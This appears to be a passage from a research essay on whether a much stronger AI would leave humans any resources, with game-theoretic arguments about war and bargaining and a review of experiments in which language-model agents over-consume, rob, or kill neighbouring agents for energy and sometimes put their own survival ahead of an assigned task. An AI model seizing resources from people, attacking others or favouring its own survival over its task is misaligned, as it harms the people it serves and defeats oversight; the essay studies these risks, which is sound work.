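Even if the AI is certain to win, it does better by leaving people 1 unit than by fighting. This is the best argument for bargaining as a restraint, because it doesn't require people to have any chance of winning. They only have to be able to make a war destructive and to convince the AI that they would if it refused to deal.

But that ability may shrink along with their chance of winning. If the AI could seize everything while destroying only a hundredth of a unit, it would leave people at most a hundredth to avoid a fight. If the AI also had all the bargaining power, it could offer people only what they would expect from a war, which is nothing if they are sure to lose.

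A war might also start because the AI is about to become much stronger. Suppose the 10 units are land, the AI has an even chance of winning this year, and everyone expects it to be certain to win next year. It could promise to leave people 5 units for good, and both sides would prefer that to a war now. But next year the AI could demand the land back, and people would then keep 2 units at most. Unless the AI can commit itself to keeping its promise, people do better to fight this year for an expected 4.

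Some protection might also last, because strength may depend on who holds what as well as on ability. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) constructs games in which powerful agents can overcome all the others from nearly every starting point, but in a few exceptional cases the weaker agents can defend what they have. People might be in a similar position if they controlled something an AI couldn't do without, such as its electricity supply. The AI would then have a strong reason to find another supply, so this protection could be temporary.

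An AI might also leave people resources because it wanted what they produced. This could restrain it even if people couldn't resist, but only if what they gave the AI was worth more to it than the resources they used. If a person uses 3 units of energy, and the AI could make 5 units of goods with that energy, it gains from leaving the person alone only if it gets more than 5 units of goods in return. The better the AI became at making things itself, the harder it would be for people to produce enough.

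A requirement to give reasons could restrain an AI of any strength if the AI followed it. If nobody else could enforce the rule, the AI would have to care about it for its own sake, and it would then want something besides resources. The set of accepted reasons would also matter, because an AI that could persuade people to accept new reasons might justify taking whatever it liked.

The gap might also be smaller than it looks if several AIs were about equally strong, because they could keep one another in check and any of them might want people as allies. But in the first row of the table of inborn strengths, where no one person can overpower the other two, two of them share everything and the third gets nothing. If two AIs made a bargain like that, people could be left with nothing even though neither AI could take everything alone.

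## What do experiments with artificial agents show?

Some language models keep consuming a resource long after consuming more starts to lower their reward, and some kill a neighbouring agent to take what it has. Experimenters have rarely changed the reward while keeping everything else the same, so it is hard to tell whether an open-ended reward causes this behaviour. No published experiment appears to test the jungle model's prediction directly.

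### Consuming past the target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple tasks that lasted 100 steps. In one, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each step the model chose how much to consume, a random change moved the level up or down, and the model saw the new level and its reward. The reward fell if the level strayed too far in either direction, so the task had a satiation point, and consuming well past it lowered the reward. The researchers ran each task ten times each with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024.

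Both models could usually manage one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often did well for a while, then let one rise far above its target and neglected the other. In one run, GPT-4o mini had let a quantity rise nearly 300 units too high by step 28. Soon afterwards it consumed 15 more units, then 20, then 25. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units at a time, and the level was almost 11,000 above the target.

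In another task, the model could harvest up to 10 units per step, divided between two resources. The more it had of one resource, the less reward each additional unit brought, so the best strategy was to collect both evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. If the reward were, for example, the sum of the square roots of the two totals, this split would earn about 45, compared with about 50 for an even one.

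Both models did much better at this task when the prompt included a sentence saying that balance was beneficial. The reward rule was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the prompt.

### Were the models trying to get more?

In the target task, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by 5 units at a time, as if it were continuing a series of numbers. The supply was unlimited and the prompt set no maximum, so a model maximizing one quantity could have requested a million units at the first step.

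The same thing seems to have happened in the harvesting task. In one run with the helpful sentence, GPT-4o mini harvested 5 units of each resource, then 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, until it reached 0 and 10, the furthest the rules allowed. It was still choosing 0 and 10 at the end of the run.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may copy the pattern of their own recent actions, fall back on maximising when confused, or treat a gain in one objective as making up for a loss in another. A later abstract of *BioBlue* proposes the copying explanation but leaves open why the failures occur only with several objectives. Researchers could test whether copying is the cause by showing the model only the current levels and rewards, and not its earlier choices, in which case the drift should stop if the explanation is right.

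It is unclear how common the failures are. Some runs went well to the end, and in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta print selected examples without total scores. They explain that averages would hide the patterns, since failures start at different steps and one run may favour the first objective while another favours the second. That is a good reason to look at individual runs, but a failure rate would still be useful.

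These tasks had only one agent, so it took nothing from anyone. If it had been the strongest of several agents sharing a limited supply, the others would have been just as badly off whether it took everything because more was still rewarded or because it kept repeating its last action. A satiation point in the reward doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop there.

*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposes a set of tests involving several agents. The test environments cover targets, diminishing returns and resource sharing, and are meant to expose failures such as the depletion of a shared supply.

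### Requests from a shared pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, three scenarios that test whether a group of language models can share a common resource without exhausting it. The scenarios involve restraint in using a shared pool, whereas the jungle model involves taking what a weaker agent already holds.

A later study, *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), did vary the objective, giving some agents the goal of serving their own interests and others the goal of increasing total welfare. It also varied whether requests were capped and whether agents could see the cap. The whole study had 5,280 episodes.

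One worry was that agents would treat a visible maximum as a target. Among agents whose need was below 30, self-interested ones asked for exactly the maximum in 7 of 256 decisions, and those with the welfare objective did so in 16 of 256. The more generous objective therefore didn't make agents less likely to ask for the maximum in this test. When the rules also told agents to request only what they needed, neither group ever asked for exactly the maximum.

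The rules also affected excess requests by GPT-4.1 Mini agents with the welfare objective. The study's measure of these requests averaged 0.64 with no maximum, 0.07 with a visible maximum, and zero when the instruction about need was added. The study describes these comparisons between rules as post hoc, meaning the researchers had not planned them in advance.

Even a planned comparison of this kind wouldn't test a satiation point, because a maximum request, like a cap on capacity, limits what an agent can get and doesn't show how much it would take without the limit. Both objectives could also be open-ended, since an agent can try to increase total welfare indefinitely.

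### Killing for energy

In Masumori and Ikegami's *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents live on a grid, use up energy at every step and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt explains these rules but doesn't give the agents a goal.

In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no other energy was available. An agent that stayed still used 1 unit per step, so killing the other could roughly double the time it had left. The researchers tested eight models with the standard prompt and again with one extra sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

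| Model | Attacks, standard prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, standard prompt | Sharing, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
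| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% |

These figures are imprecise because they appear to come from only six trials per model and prompt. Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages also fit six trials. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the extra sentence had no effect and the same six attacks fell at random among the twelve trials, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the paper's text and its table of results also differ on which prompt eliminated the attacks.

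Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop for GPT-4o reflects a genuine survival instinct, which the model doesn't apply to a game. The model may instead have been continuing a story. The standard prompt describes a world where agents can starve or kill, then asks the agent for its "thoughts and feelings". Adding a sentence about a game could change the story. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

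They trace the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. But all eight models learned from human writing, and five never attacked in this test, so the differences must come from something else in how developers built or trained the models. The differences don't simply follow size or capability, since GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 were among the five.

Neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor GPT-4o mini attacked here, and Haiku shared its energy in most trials. In *BioBlue*, which tested only these two models, both consumed far more than was sensible. A general tendency to acquire resources does not easily explain this difference.

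In a larger simulation with up to 60 agents, one model's behavior was closer to satiation. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed where they were, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. Neither model was given an explicit objective, so a cap on reward can't explain the difference.

In another test, the researchers did assign a goal, collecting treasure. When the only route led through deadly poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33%, while GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always complied. This doesn't establish that GPT-4o valued survival above the task, because a dead agent can't collect treasure, so even an agent that cared only about treasure might avoid the poison.

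None of these tests ranked agents by strength. Any agent could kill any neighbour, so the outcome depended on who attacked first, whereas in the jungle a weak agent cannot defeat a stronger one by attacking first.

### Robbery under a single ruler

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave agents different strengths. Each of the nine agents, all run by GPT-3.5, started with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Each day an agent ate 1 unit of food and could farm, trade, donate or rob. The victim of a robbery could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate. It could no longer refuse to be robbed by that agent, but the robber was expected to protect it from others.

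The stronger agent won a fight only somewhat more often than the weaker one. Dai and colleagues chose a range of strengths in which the strongest of nine agents would typically beat the weakest about 64% of the time. They kept the range narrow so that one agent wouldn't dominate too early. They therefore deliberately avoided the situation that the jungle model describes.

In each of the four baseline runs, all the other agents eventually submitted to a single ruler. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery made up 39% of actions before there was a single ruler and 4% afterwards, while farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign.

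The rules made this outcome likely. The number of independent agents could fall but never rise, because submission was permanent and subordinates followed their superior into any new submission.

The ruler in these experiments most resembles the strongest agent in the jungle, because nobody below it could refuse it anything. It didn't take everything, but limited wants are only one possible explanation. It could rob only one agent a day. It could also farm, and 10 units of land produced an average of 5 units of food a day, much more than it needed to eat. Agents were also told in the prompt that robbing subordinates wouldn't bring them more fame.

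The prompt also shaped the earlier violence by telling agents that they were self-centred and "not restrained by any ethical considerations", and that an agent with less than 1 unit of food would rob next. The high initial rate of robbery is therefore weak evidence about what GPT-3.5 would do without such instructions.

Dai and colleagues varied something like the size of an agent's wants by including in each agent's prompt a number for "covetousness", its desire for more than it needed. Changing this number had no clear effect. But the prompt described a scale from 1.1 to 1.6, and only about 4% of draws from the distribution they report would fall within it. The model may not have interpreted values outside the scale as intended, or it may have largely ignored the number.

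Settings unrelated to the agents' wants had larger effects. When the researchers restricted the model to its more probable responses, the agents only robbed and resisted. When agents could remember only the previous day, they took much longer to accept a ruler, if they accepted one at all.

### When attacking earns more than eating

A language model's earlier training affects how it behaves in every experiment. Researchers can avoid this by training agents from scratch with reinforcement learning, so that the agents learn only from the game's rewards.

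*Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a scenario called Jungle, which shares only its name with Piccione and Rubinstein's model. Twenty agents moved around a field with 12 sources of food. Eating earned a reward, attacking another agent earned a larger one, and attacking an empty space brought a small penalty. The researchers trained the agents for 2,000 episodes and tested them in 30 runs of 120 steps.

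Agents trained with the paper's own method, which combines information from neighbouring agents, rarely attacked. Agents trained with two older methods fought fiercely, made sneak attacks, and earned less on average. All the agents had the same reward rule, so the difference came from how they learned.

*Learning to Share in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same scenario but let agents learn to share their rewards with their neighbours, which gave each agent a stake in how others did. Average rewards were higher than with any other method in the comparison. Changing the agents' objectives therefore made a difference, but the change was to whose reward counted. The researchers didn't compare a reward that stops rising with one that doesn't, and the scenario doesn't rank agents by strength.

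### The missing experiment

A direct test needs a fixed ranking by strength, a fixed supply, and a reward that is capped in some runs and uncapped in others. It could use the earlier example of ten units and three agents. The units start in a pile, and every agent knows the ranking. On each turn, an agent can take any amount from the pile or from any weaker agent, and the attempt always succeeds.

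If the agents' reward for *x* units is *x*, the theory predicts that the strongest ends up with all ten. If the reward is min(*x*, 4), it predicts that the two strongest get 4 each and the weakest gets 2, provided that agents don't keep units they can't use. Deducting 0.001 per unit held would discourage this.

The most informative runs would use the reward function *x*/(1 + *x*), which keeps rising toward a ceiling of 1 without reaching it. The tenth unit still adds about 0.009, which is more than the deduction, so the strongest agent should again take everything. If it left something for the others, that would suggest a ceiling on reward can restrain a trained agent in a way the theory doesn't predict.

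The experimenter could separate the effects of reward and capacity by first letting each agent hold only four units and then raising the limit to ten. The strongest agent should then take more if its reward is *x*, but not if its reward is min(*x*, 4).

To keep the prompt from determining the result, every run should use the same wording and show the reward for each amount in a table, without words such as "rob", "survive" or "game". The experimenter could then repeat the runs with other wordings. To check whether training on human writing affects the result, small networks trained from scratch could play the same game. If these networks took all ten units for a reward of *x* and language models did not, the language models' restraint would probably come from their earlier training.

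For the networks, the supply should also differ between training and testing. Suppose the reward stops rising at four units but training provides only four. The strongest agent would never have a reason to stop during training. When it later faced ten units, it might take them all, as the maze agent that trained with too few keys later collected more than it could use.

An experimenter would need about 58 runs under each condition, not just six trials, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 25% in how often the strongest agent takes everything, at the usual 5% significance level. Some runs should last at least 100 steps, because the failures in *BioBlue* often began after a long period of good behaviour.

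Gans's first proposition follows logically from its assumptions, so no experimental result could refute it. The experiment would test whether trained agents fit those assumptions. If a language model could gain a point by taking the last unit but left it for a weaker agent, something besides points would be affecting its choice. The experimenter could then raise the reward for that unit to 10 points, then 100, to see how large it must be before the model takes the unit.
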